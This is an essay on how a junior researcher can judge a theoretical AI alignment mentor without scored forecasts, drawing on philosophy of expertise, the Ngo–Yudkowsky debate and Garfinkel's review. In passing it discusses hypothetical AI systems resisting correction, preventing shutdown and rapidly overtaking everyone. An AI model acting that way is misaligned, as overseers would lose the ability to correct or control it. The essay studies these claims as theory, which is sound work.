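# Judging a theory mentor's reliability when no predictions have been tested

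## Why a junior researcher cannot easily check a senior theorist

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the work is experimental, meaning that researchers train a model, change something and measure the result. In the smaller, theoretical part, researchers define idealised agents, prove theorems about them, and use those theorems to argue for conclusions about AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet. A theory mentor is a senior researcher who supervises this conceptual or mathematical work. The mentor's framework is the connected set of concepts, theorems and assumptions from which the mentor draws conclusions about AI.

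Suppose a new researcher, just out of a mathematics degree, is offered a year with a senior theorist as mentor and has two weeks to decide. The mentor has published a dozen proofs, and argues in several long essays that sufficiently capable AI systems will resist correction by their developers and that one open problem about idealised agents is blocking a solution. The mentor has never published a forecast with a date and a probability that anyone later scored. Some people the researcher respects speak highly of the mentor, while others think the mentor's framework has little to do with neural networks.

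The newcomer would rely on this mentor for four different things, some much easier to check than others, so one overall judgment of the mentor's reliability is too coarse.

The correctness of the proofs is the easiest thing to check. Any mathematician in the relevant area can read them today without having an opinion about AI, and a newcomer with the right degree can work through many of them in a few weeks.

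An applicability claim is the claim that a formal result or abstraction describes real AI systems, and even a flawless proof does not support it. For example, a theorem might show that any agent with a certain kind of fixed goal will, under stated conditions, prevent its operators from switching it off. The theorem applies to a language model only if training produces something close enough to that agent. Machine learning researchers can investigate whether this is true of existing models, though they may disagree about what counts as close enough. Nobody, including the mentor, can investigate it for systems that do not exist yet.

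Forecasts about AI need little expertise to check once their date has passed, provided the forecaster worded them precisely. Before that date nobody can score them. (Whether a theory has to make successful predictions before it earns any trust is itself a matter of dispute.)

A student relies on the mentor most for choosing problems, because the choice determines how the year will go, but this is also the hardest judgement to check. It may take years to see that a choice was good, and nobody observes what the student would have achieved on a different problem. Experienced researchers in neighbouring areas can offer useful opinions, but not measurements.

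Outside the proofs, the newcomer has to rely largely on proxies, which are observable signs used in place of accuracy when nobody can measure it, such as a reputation or the careers of former students. The newcomer must use these to decide how far to defer to the mentor, that is, how far to move their own belief towards the mentor's because the mentor holds it. Grundmann's *Experts*, a handbook chapter on how laypeople can identify experts, describes the extreme form of deference, in which a layperson accepts all of someone's judgments in a domain whatever other reasons the layperson may have. That may suit a patient, but it suits a researcher in training rather badly. In one of Grundmann's examples, Max cannot do advanced mathematics, but he can form any number of true mathematical beliefs because a friend who is a world-famous mathematician answers all his questions immediately. Max is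 still not an expert, because he can do none of the reasoning himself. A student who simply adopts the mentor's conclusions is in the same position, with the added risk that the mentor is wrong.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) finds the general difficulty in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's version, the novice/two-expert problem, a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in such cases blind, but Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes have good reasons for believing one expert over the other. The junior researcher with the offer may talk to only one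 theorist, but the problem still applies, because the colleagues who think the framework irrelevant are the second expert.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements are ones the novice may be able to check, either immediately or later. Whether a statement is esoteric depends on who is judging it and when. The prediction that the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, adds that a simple prediction such as rain tomorrow is not esoteric when someone makes it, only not yet verifiable. The difference matters for alignment because astronomers could already work out the eclipse in 2000,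 whereas the mentor and the mentor's critics disagree about whether anyone can already work out how a future AI system will behave.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track record.

A theorist's arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can judge neither the specialized premises nor how strongly they support the conclusion, though Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something from how an expert handles objections. Agreement among experts adds weight only to the extent that they reached their view with some independence. Appraisals by other experts are harder to rely on in a small field, where the people best placed to vouch for a theorist may well be co-authors and former students.

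Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. An alignment theorist's bias is more likely to come from a career invested in one framework. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole research group than about money, partly because they are so hard for a novice to see. He mentions groups that habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding.

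The remaining evidence is track record, meaning all of a person's past checkable claims and how they turned out, including the misses. Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a novice can have. If someone repeatedly makes claims that novices cannot judge at the time but can confirm later, the novice may infer that this person knows something, even without understanding how they know it. The novice can also extend this inference to others, since people with a proven record train others and can vouch for them. But the mentor in the example has no such record, and Grundmann thinks this gap is common because prediction records suit astrophysics or experimental chemistry but not mathematics or philosophy. Alignment theory falls between the two groups because it takes many of its methods from mathematics and philosophy but draws conclusions about what machines will do.

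Grundmann's own fallback is to trust people selected by science's usual standards (training, open competition, critical scrutiny) and then follow the consensus among them. A newcomer might use this to confirm that the mentor is a competent scientist, but cannot use it to choose a framework when competent scientists disagree about it.

A scored record would not have settled everything either. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who try to estimate the bias of a coin. The bias has six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and updates with a personal amount of error, and all of them can see how well everybody's past predictions have done. In the baseline version they rank one another but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other version they also listen to the scientists with the best records, so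 that for each hypothesis about the coin

new credence = (1 − *c*) × (average credence of the chosen informants) + *c* × (credence from one's own evidence),

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from scientist to scientist. One would expect listening to the best performers to help. It lowered average accuracy, and it greatly weakened the correlation between a scientist's standing in the community and the accuracy of that scientist's beliefs. Huang's explanation is that some scientists are lucky in the early rounds and the rest move towards them. After that, opinions lie so close together that the records can hardly separate good judges from fortunate ones. When everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening to anybody, accuracy improved a great deal.

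This is a toy model, and Huang is careful about extrapolating from it. Still, alignment theorists rarely get new data, unlike the scientists in the model, who get a new data point from the coin every round. A mentor whose reputation is based on one or two early claims that turned out right is roughly like the lucky scientist in round three, and this is harder to notice when colleagues have since moved towards the mentor's views.

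### Cognitive islands

Nguyen's paper is about why outsiders can judge some fields much more easily than others. Many fields have a test whose result an ordinary adult can understand, and Nguyen calls these fields obvious. If a car would not start this morning but starts after a mechanic works on it, the owner can count this in the mechanic's favour without any mechanical knowledge. Nguyen calls a field subtle if it has no such test for non-experts. Number theory is one of his candidates, since he could not tell a good proof in it from machine-made nonsense.

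Outsiders can check a subtle field indirectly, through another field whose results they can test. Laypeople cannot judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode. An outsider who trusts the engineers on these grounds has a reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen calls this indirect calibration, a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. For Kitcher, a scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own, and indirectly by using the opinions of other scientists she has already assessed. Nguyen applies the idea to whole fields.

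A cognitive island is a field that has no test non-experts can read and no link to another field with such a test. Only an expert can recognise another expert in such a field. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. He also describes cognitive swamps, where tests and links exist but are so obscure that outsiders can make little use of them for a time. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

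Nguyen reports, and rejects, Michael Cholbi's argument that moral expertise is of no use to anyone, because only experts can recognise a moral expert and they need no advice. Nguyen shows that the argument, if it worked, would apply to every cognitive island, but objects that it treats people as either complete novices or complete experts. Most people who look for advice are somewhere in between, and even experts consult one another.

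In one of the cases he gives in reply, an academic adviser keeps raising new arguments against a student's considered views, and on reflection the student usually finds these arguments better than their original reasons. The student has relied on their own judgment throughout, but still gains good reason to think the adviser is more expert. A junior alignment researcher is a partial expert of this sort, so Cholbi's argument does not rule out choosing a mentor sensibly.

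The choice is still risky because the newcomer judges mentors with half-formed abilities, and any errors in those abilities will affect the judgment. Nguyen calls this danger a runaway echo chamber. It threatens anyone who relies on experts to check their beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose the experts, and has no independent check on either. Suppose the newcomer came to alignment through essays like the mentor's and absorbed a false assumption from them, say that any highly capable system must behave as though it had a single fixed goal. The newcomer will then find theorists who share the assumption clear and deep, and will think those who reject it are missing the point. After a year of supervision by one of the theorists who seemed clear, the assumption will feel like common knowledge, even though nobody has been lazy or dishonest.

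Students in an echo chamber also find it hard to tell from the inside that anything is wrong. Nguyen's examples of genuine superiority also include a friend who explains a person's intuitions far better than that person could, but students in an echo chamber have that experience too. Nguyen thinks a credential for good judgment wouldn't help either, because when people on a cognitive island disagree deeply, each camp will rank the experts by its own standards and no credential will satisfy them all.

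### How isolated is alignment theory?

Nguyen does not discuss AI, and his two conditions give a mixed answer when one applies them to alignment theory.

Claims about future systems have no test like the car owner's. If the mentor argues that some method would keep a far more capable AI under human control, a layperson cannot watch the method succeed or fail, because no such AI exists. Some claims about present models, however, have tests whose results take only modest expertise to read, because the trained model either does the predicted thing or does not.

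Alignment theory has many links to other fields, since it uses mathematics throughout and studies machine learning, but a link helps a newcomer check a theory mainly when the other field depends on the theory's results. Nuclear engineers depend on physics, so if the physics were badly wrong, their reactors would probably not work. Mathematics doesn't depend on alignment theory in this way, and would be unaffected if a particular alignment framework were badly wrong. The high standing of mathematics is therefore a reason to trust the theorist's tools, but very little evidence about how well the theorist uses them. For alignment to have a link like the one between physics and nuclear engineering, people outside the framework, such as machine learning engineers, would have to depend on its results for something that visibly works.

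A theorist's good proofs are evidence of good judgment in general only if the sub-fields involved are not isolated from one another. Nguyen accepts roughly this inference when he imagines trusting a friend on moral questions where he has a blind spot himself, because the friend has been sound on neighbouring questions that he can judge. But skill in proving theorems and skill in guessing which idealisation fits a neural network may be less closely related than two sorts of moral question. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses epistemic trespassing, in which a real expert adjudicates questions in a field where he or she lacks competence, and holds that trespassers are typically far less reliable than the specialists. A fine mathematician who makes claims about what training does to neural networks may be trespassing, and the newcomer is poorly placed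 to tell.

So alignment theory is partly isolated, to a degree that depends on the kind of claim. Anyone with the training can check its proofs. Its claims to apply to existing models are in something like Nguyen's swamp. Claims about systems that nobody has built are close to being an island, and so is the choice of problems wherever it rests on such claims. As new AI systems appear, some old claims about future systems become claims about present ones.

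### Giving up on ranking experts

Levy thinks that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He objects that applying Goldman's five criteria in a persistent dispute takes expertise, though he accepts them as marks of reliability and agrees that people use them.

Many of Levy's examples come from climate change. Contrarians attribute the scientific consensus to groupthink, and a novice can't judge that charge without knowing how much scientists in the field normally defer to one another. When contrarians are criticized for their financial interests, they respond that climate scientists depend on grants. Some contrarians have also had impressive credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Track records are hard for a novice to compare because contrarians dispute the climate record itself. Levy thinks a novice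 who tries to settle any of these disputes unaided is doing the lay equivalent of trespassing.

He argues that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This leads people who trust good universities and journals to good experts, but someone who starts with bad sources can check credentials and funding just as carefully and go further wrong. The newcomer who asks a friend about the mentor is extending trust this way, and if the friend learnt about alignment from the same essays, the friend's good opinion adds little evidence.

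This leaves the novice with the advice to trust well, which Levy concedes "may not be very useful advice". Everyone else has the collective task of making the outward signs of trustworthiness match real reliability more closely. Levy compares this to commerce, where trade associations and stock exchanges grew up once buyers could no longer know their sellers personally. In alignment theory, the equivalents might be referees from other disciplines or public registers of forecasts.

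Levy's argument only partly applies to a junior researcher. He writes about people who will never acquire the relevant expertise, and Goldman makes the same assumption explicitly. A junior researcher is acquiring it, and can check a proof this month and perhaps, next year, a claim that the theory applies to a current model. The junior researcher also doesn't need to rank the mentor overall. Accepting the offer for the mathematical training requires little more than trusting the proofs.

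Adopting the mentor's view of which problems matter, and spending several years on them, requires trust in the claims nearest to the island. Levy seems to be right about those claims, since no list of criteria can replace expertise that perhaps nobody has yet. The newcomer can still ask other people they already trust, such as a former mathematics supervisor or a machine learning engineer with no stake in the framework. Their opinions are much weaker evidence than a test would be, but the newcomer came to trust them for reasons unrelated to alignment, so these people weren't chosen because of a mistaken assumption about AI.

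## Whether a theory must make successful predictions before it earns trust

The mentor in the example has never made a forecast that anyone scored. Critics may distrust the framework for this reason, and the mentor may reply that a theory can earn trust in other ways. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment theorists, had this argument in public in 2021, during a series of typed conversations about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In one conversation, they spent most of an hour on whether expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky relies on heavily, had ever predicted anything.

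Expected utility theory describes how an agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and works out for each action

expected utility = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome).

An expected utility maximizer weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the largest total, so it prefers a 60 per cent chance of 10 units of value to a certain 5. Economists apply this theory to people, but Yudkowsky applies it to anything that steers the world towards particular results, whether or not it thinks in numbers or words. One of his reasons is that an agent whose choices fit no such weighting will accept a series of trades that drains its money, though critics dispute how much this shows about real AI systems.

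### The argument about advance predictions

Ngo began by asking whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans had reached the moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna. Ngo replied that he was asking specifically for successful advance predictions, claims that somebody had derived from the theory before the outcome was known and that had then come true.

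Yudkowsky said the theory had made few successful predictions, because its deep predictions were "covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. A sceptic will call that common sense and give evolutionary psychology no credit, although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it.

Ngo accepted that most predictions of a powerful theory would be of things people already knew. But people had still derived a range of novel predictions from evolution, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was equally powerful. Yudkowsky then predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the ways the future might go, and multiply the two when it divides limited resources between plans. Nobody had confirmed this,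 so Ngo repeated that he had asked for successful predictions. Yudkowsky turned to things anyone can confirm. People want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it. He said his forecasts of catastrophe rested on nothing more exotic than this.

Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit what people already know. Yudkowsky denied this, saying it happens only when a fallible person derives the predictions invalidly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly was the point in dispute. A newcomer likewise can't take for granted that a mentor's derivations are valid.

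Yudkowsky's main defence was that the subject offers very little data. He said there are only two major data points for general optimisation processes, natural selection and human beings. A careful thinker can still ask what a theory implies about them, even though the outcomes are already known. A theory's implication about something already observed is called a retrodiction, and Yudkowsky holds that a valid one is real evidence. He thinks people overlook this evidence because they forget that the world could have been different. For example, organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead of wanting things connected with reproduction. In his view, those who refuse to reason from the two cases end up relying on some other, unstated theory.

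Ngo drew the opposite lesson from the shortage of data. The theory claims to describe intelligent agency in general, but nobody had used it to predict anything new about either of the only two major examples, which he considered a serious omission.

Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, and that he held his conclusions less firmly than he would with one. With a theory like thermodynamics, he said, he would simply tell people that they were proposing a perpetual motion machine. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky seemed to deny that missing predictions were a warning sign at all. People have often overrated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and Ngo thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this.

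Yudkowsky's appeal to common sense has a weakness he didn't address. If everybody already expects people to look for ways round regulations, seeing them do it gives no reason to prefer expected utility theory to a looser view in which people have some goals along with habits and loyalties. The two views differ about what a highly capable AI would do, and everyday examples don't show which is right.

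Ngo's standard was also hard to apply. When asked what novel prediction the notion of probability had ever made, he named most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility, though he thought this would be too easy. A reader of the published transcript later suggested counting reinforcement learning, in which engineers train programs to maximise a reward. Its central equation is a consistency condition on expected utilities. These programs show that the theory is useful for building things, but the argument about AI risk depends on the further claim that a system trained in some other way will come to work like this, which they don't show.

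### Whether the theory is definite enough to predict anything

In written comments after the transcript appeared, Ngo raised a stronger objection. He now doubted that expected utility theory was definite enough to be wrong, except in a few artificial settings where its terms have exact meanings. He thought most attempts to unify very different phenomena fail at this stage because they are closer to suggestive metaphors than to theories. In a deliberately exaggerated comparison, he likened asking why expected utility theory is wrong about AI to asking why fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but nobody could say what would count as a mistake.

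On this account, asking for advance predictions, like asking someone to bet, helps separate a theory's real implications from stories made up afterwards. Ngo added that he was asking what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb the theorist's intuitions, rather than telling Yudkowsky what to believe. A newcomer with two weeks to decide is one of these observers.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was holding two different kinds of idea to one standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it gained credibility when astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is more like calculus, a tool for organising what one knows. It would have been odd to ask Newton for an impressive product of calculus before letting him apply it to the planets. The sensible question was whether the planets moved as his equations described.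 For AI, the equivalent question is how anyone knows that a real system ends up close to the abstraction.

Ngo agreed about Newton, but only because the link between calculus and planetary motion is so exact that there is little chance of confusion. He compared Yudkowsky's idea of goal-directed thinking to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity. If Soros told him that the theory predicted some event, he wouldn't know whether the event supported it, because he couldn't tell what the theory ruled out.

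Ngo and Yudkowsky are closer here than they were in the original conversation. Both accept that somebody has to show that real AI systems resemble the abstraction, and Ngo also wants "resemble" to mean something definite. Yudkowsky had his own reason to take this seriously. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that he made an old mistake about recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves) by applying a sound argument to the wrong subject, and that he might be wrong about other things in a similar way.

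A claim stated in advance can still be too vague to test. In a later session with Yudkowsky, Ngo offered the advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". If an AI system proved a difficult new theorem, one person might say that it had matched patterns very fast and another that it must have reasoned deeply, and nothing in the prediction's wording would settle the disagreement. In the same session, Ngo observed that Yudkowsky's view didn't seem to rule out narrow AI systems writing papers that pass peer review, because Yudkowsky had a low opinion of peer review. Ngo thought this position was reasonable, but it left them with fewer tests whose results they would predict differently.

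### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, answered the request for predictions with an example from biology. He knew of no experimental results on it, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and it can often convert one substance into another and back. We wouldn't expect it to waste energy by running both conversions at once. Wentworth argued that utility theory extends this idea to any number of substances and reactions. At any given time, we should be able to assign a value to each substance, including the molecules that carry energy, so that the bacterium suppresses every reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products.

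A small case shows what this rules out. Suppose a cell can turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A, and each step uses up one unit of an energy carrier E. For all three reactions to run together, the values *v* would have to satisfy

*v*(A) + *v*(E) ≤ *v*(B)

*v*(B) + *v*(E) ≤ *v*(C)

*v*(C) + *v*(E) ≤ *v*(A).

Adding the three lines and cancelling leaves 3*v*(E) ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell, so at least one of the reactions should be off. A cell that ran the whole loop would end up with the same substances and less energy, like the agent that trades its money away.

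This version involves no uncertainty. Wentworth also sketched a version with uncertainty, for organisms that store resources such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism may meet later, with weights that are consistent across resources. He described this prediction as less developed.

Wentworth expected exceptions, especially in the networks that cells use for signalling. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly, and his simple model leaves out the value of information. He therefore added a fallback prediction that if a cell appears to waste resources, biologists who look closely will probably find that the apparent waste has a use they hadn't understood. He said that if they look and find nothing new, that is a very big strike against the theory.

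One commenter worried that this meant no result could refute the theory. Another defended Wentworth with a comparison to thermodynamics, which limits an engine's efficiency to that of an ideal Carnot engine. If an engine seemed to exceed that limit, a physicist would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics. But enough such engines, or a better theory that explained both the old and new observations, could still change the physicist's mind.

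The comparison only partly helps Wentworth. A third reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines, so even this textbook prediction is wrong unless someone states exactly where it applies. The worried commenter replied that a sound theory may still not suit a new subject, and that whoever extends it has to justify the extension. Defenders of the analogy answered that thermodynamics follows from more basic facts about physics, so a critic has to find the faulty step, not just complain about missing predictions. That is fair for someone who has followed the derivation, but Ngo thought it put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since people also claim deep links between advanced AI and capitalism, or between intelligence and ethics, and an outsider can't be expected to refute each one before doubting it.

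Physicists can measure the energy going into an engine, but a biologist who wants to find a useful function for a puzzling reaction can nearly always think of one. The fallback prediction would be much stronger if Wentworth and a sceptical biologist agreed beforehand on what would count as a function and how long to look for one.

Wentworth gave an example of the kind Ngo had asked for, and Ngo called it very useful and wanted more. If experiments confirmed it, they would show that the theory describes cells that natural selection has refined over a very long time. They would be weaker evidence that the theory describes neural networks, which come from a different process.

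### Why freedom matters more than timing

Philosophers have long debated whether successful prediction supports a theory more than accommodation, in which a theorist builds the theory to fit evidence already in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance and John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant. The economist John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground, not the prediction, makes the hypothesis stronger.

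In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher argues that successful predictions support a theory more than fitting evidence already known. One of his cases is Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, which covered 62 elements and predicted others. After chemists found two of these, gallium and scandium, scientists took Mendeleev's prediction of a third, eka-silicon, far more seriously. Going from 62 known elements to 64 adds too little evidence to explain this change, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions persuaded them.

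He also devised a thought experiment with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, which look random, then recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. The second person's prediction for the last toss deserves much more trust, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, and a reliable method, however unlikely, is a better explanation. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The two predictions for the last toss then seem about equally good, even though only one person predicted the first 99.

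In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that Maher has not found any scientifically significant way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. Worrall thinks it matters instead whether the theorist needed the evidence to fill in something the theory had left open. For example, astronomers had known for centuries that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally from Copernicus's central idea, because the Earth periodically passes other planets, whereas Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit. The old observation therefore gave Copernicus's theory strong support and Ptolemy's much less. *State of the field* reports that even those who think prediction is worth more mostly agree that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support.

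Probability theory makes the point exact. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio,

(probability of the observation if the theory is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if a rival theory is true).

This formula doesn't depend on when the result became known. For a result that everyone already knows, one has to use the probabilities that someone who hadn't heard it would give, which takes some honesty but is possible. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a valid retrodiction counts. Ngo's worry concerns the second probability, because a theorist who can choose how to read the theory has more chances to find a fit.

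Suppose a mentor's framework implies an observation with certainty, and a rival theory gives it a 10 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 in the framework's favour. Now suppose the framework was loose enough that the mentor could have read it in five independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance of fitting the facts under the rival theory. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4.

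| Independent readings available | Chance that at least one fits under the rival theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |

A newcomer might initially give the framework a 20 per cent chance and the rival theory 80 per cent. The fit would raise the framework's chance to 71 per cent if there were one possible reading, but only to 38 per cent if there were five. If the five readings overlapped heavily, the figure would be between the two.

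A theorist who tries many interpretations and remembers only the one that worked can honestly mistake a chance fit for evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to turn up by chance.

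The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. If a mentor makes a vague forecast and afterwards chooses among five readings of it, the ratio is again 2.4, while a retrodiction with only one possible reading still has a ratio of 10. Advance predictions are valuable mainly because a precise one fixes the reading before anyone knows which reading would fit. An outsider can check this without understanding the theory, but to judge a retrodiction, they have to find out how much choice the theorist had.

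### Questions for the mentor

The newcomer can start by asking the mentor what the framework rules out. A useful answer names something that won't happen in systems people can already study if the framework is right, but that a sensible person who rejects the framework thinks might well happen. Wentworth's claim that certain reactions in cells won't run together passes this test. The newcomer should also ask which excuses the mentor would accept if the ruled-out thing did happen. The mentor might answer that present AI systems aren't capable enough for the framework to apply. That may be true, but then the behaviour of those systems isn't evidence for the framework either, and the mentor should be able to say roughly how capable a system would have to be.

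It also helps to know who else can derive the framework's predictions. If only the mentor can, nobody else can tell how many interpretations the framework allowed. Yudkowsky told Ngo that understanding utility as he did would take homework exercises he didn't know how to prescribe, perhaps finding ways to drain money from inconsistent agents a few dozen times. Some real skills are hard to teach, so this doesn't prove the framework is empty. But Wentworth produced his prediction without Yudkowsky's help, and a biologist with no interest in AI could test it.

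Finally, the newcomer can test whether two people who use the framework derive the same prediction from it. The newcomer chooses a recent machine learning experiment whose result neither the mentor nor a former student has seen, gives each of them the description of the method, and has them write down separately what the framework implies. If they chose independently among five equally likely answers, they would agree one time in five, so agreement is up to five times as likely if the framework determines the answer. It also helps to ask a machine learning engineer who doesn't use the framework. If the engineer gives the same answer, the mentor and the student may have agreed through ordinary knowledge of the field.

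If the mentor and the former student disagree, the newcomer learns that the framework leaves room for choice, whoever is right. If they agree, the newcomer can look up the result and give it nearly full weight as evidence about the framework. If both say that the framework makes no prediction about this experiment, or about any other the newcomer can find, it could still be right about future systems, but the newcomer would have only the arguments to judge it by.

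## Checking what the mentor said about deep learning in the past

A mentor who has never published a dated forecast has usually still written something about how AI would develop. Essays about idealised agents tend to include remarks on how much computing power a human-level AI would need, which research programmes are dead ends, or how far one laboratory could get ahead of the others. Deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has come to dominate AI since about 2012, and its history bears on many of these remarks. The newcomer can therefore put together part of a track record from the mentor's old writing. It is easy to do this badly, because anyone who reads a prolific author with a verdict in mind will find passages to support it.

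### How to grade old claims

The newcomer should decide which texts and years to include before reading any of the texts. For the mentor in the example, this could be every essay and recorded debate from before 2020 on the mentor's website. That cutoff leaves several years for outcomes to become known. If the mentor has disowned some early work, the newcomer should also decide beforehand whether to include it. Grading it separately is probably best.

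The next step is to copy out every claim in these texts that later events could count for or against, in the mentor's own words and with the date. Boring and obviously correct claims belong on the list too, since leaving them out would make the mentor look less accurate. Claims too vague to grade also belong there. If 30 of the mentor's 50 claims about AI are too vague, that is some evidence that the framework rules out little.

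Before looking up any outcomes, the newcomer marks each claim as part of the framework or as a side opinion, because afterwards it is tempting to call every wrong claim a side opinion. A claim is a side opinion if somebody could accept the framework and still reject it. For example, a theorist might argue that all capable agents seek resources and also think a certain company will go bankrupt. If the company survives, that doesn't count against the theory. Mistaken side opinions still matter, because they show whether the mentor tends to be overconfident.

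The newcomer then writes down a rule for grading claims as right, wrong or undecided, including how to grade a claim that came with a probability. The newcomer must also apply this rule to a rival theorist who wrote about the same questions in the same years. Without that comparison, the newcomer can't tell a poor forecaster from a good one with a hard subject. A friend with no stake then regrades a random sample of perhaps ten claims, using only the quoted words and the rule. If the friend's grades often differ from the newcomer's, the total score means little.

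Several people have graded Yudkowsky's old claims in public, with varying care, and their results show which of these steps matter most.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's much higher figure out of respect for him.

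His two clearest examples date from 2001 or earlier. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would lead to human extinction by default. This belief was one reason for founding what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also worked on a programming language called Flare, which its designers expected to use for problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language.

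The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement, with little computing power, that finds a few deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then rapidly overtakes everyone. In the other three examples, Garfinkel criticizes how Yudkowsky judged arguments and his own past. He thinks Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive when they had large gaps, relied too heavily on the argument about agents that trade their money away, and never publicly took account of his earlier misses.

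A grader who followed the procedure would weight the six examples differently. The nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 timeline clearly turned out wrong, but neither follows from the theory of agents that Yudkowsky defends today, and he has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. The basement scenario is closer to his framework, and some of the evidence on it is now available. The criticisms of his arguments can't be checked against an outcome, and Garfinkel readily admits that they depend on whether one agrees with him about the arguments.

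He also admitted that he "cherry-picked" the examples because they were bad. He expected a full review to give a better impression, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something. He thought the selection was fair in this case because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes.

Selection is a bigger problem than this defence allows. Suppose two theorists each made 60 checkable claims, and one got 80 per cent of them right while the other got 40 per cent. The first has 12 misses and the second has 36, so a critic could easily list six for either. The list alone barely helps to distinguish the good forecaster from the poor one. It can still be informative if the misses are of a kind that good forecasters hardly ever make, which is more or less what Garfinkel went on to argue.

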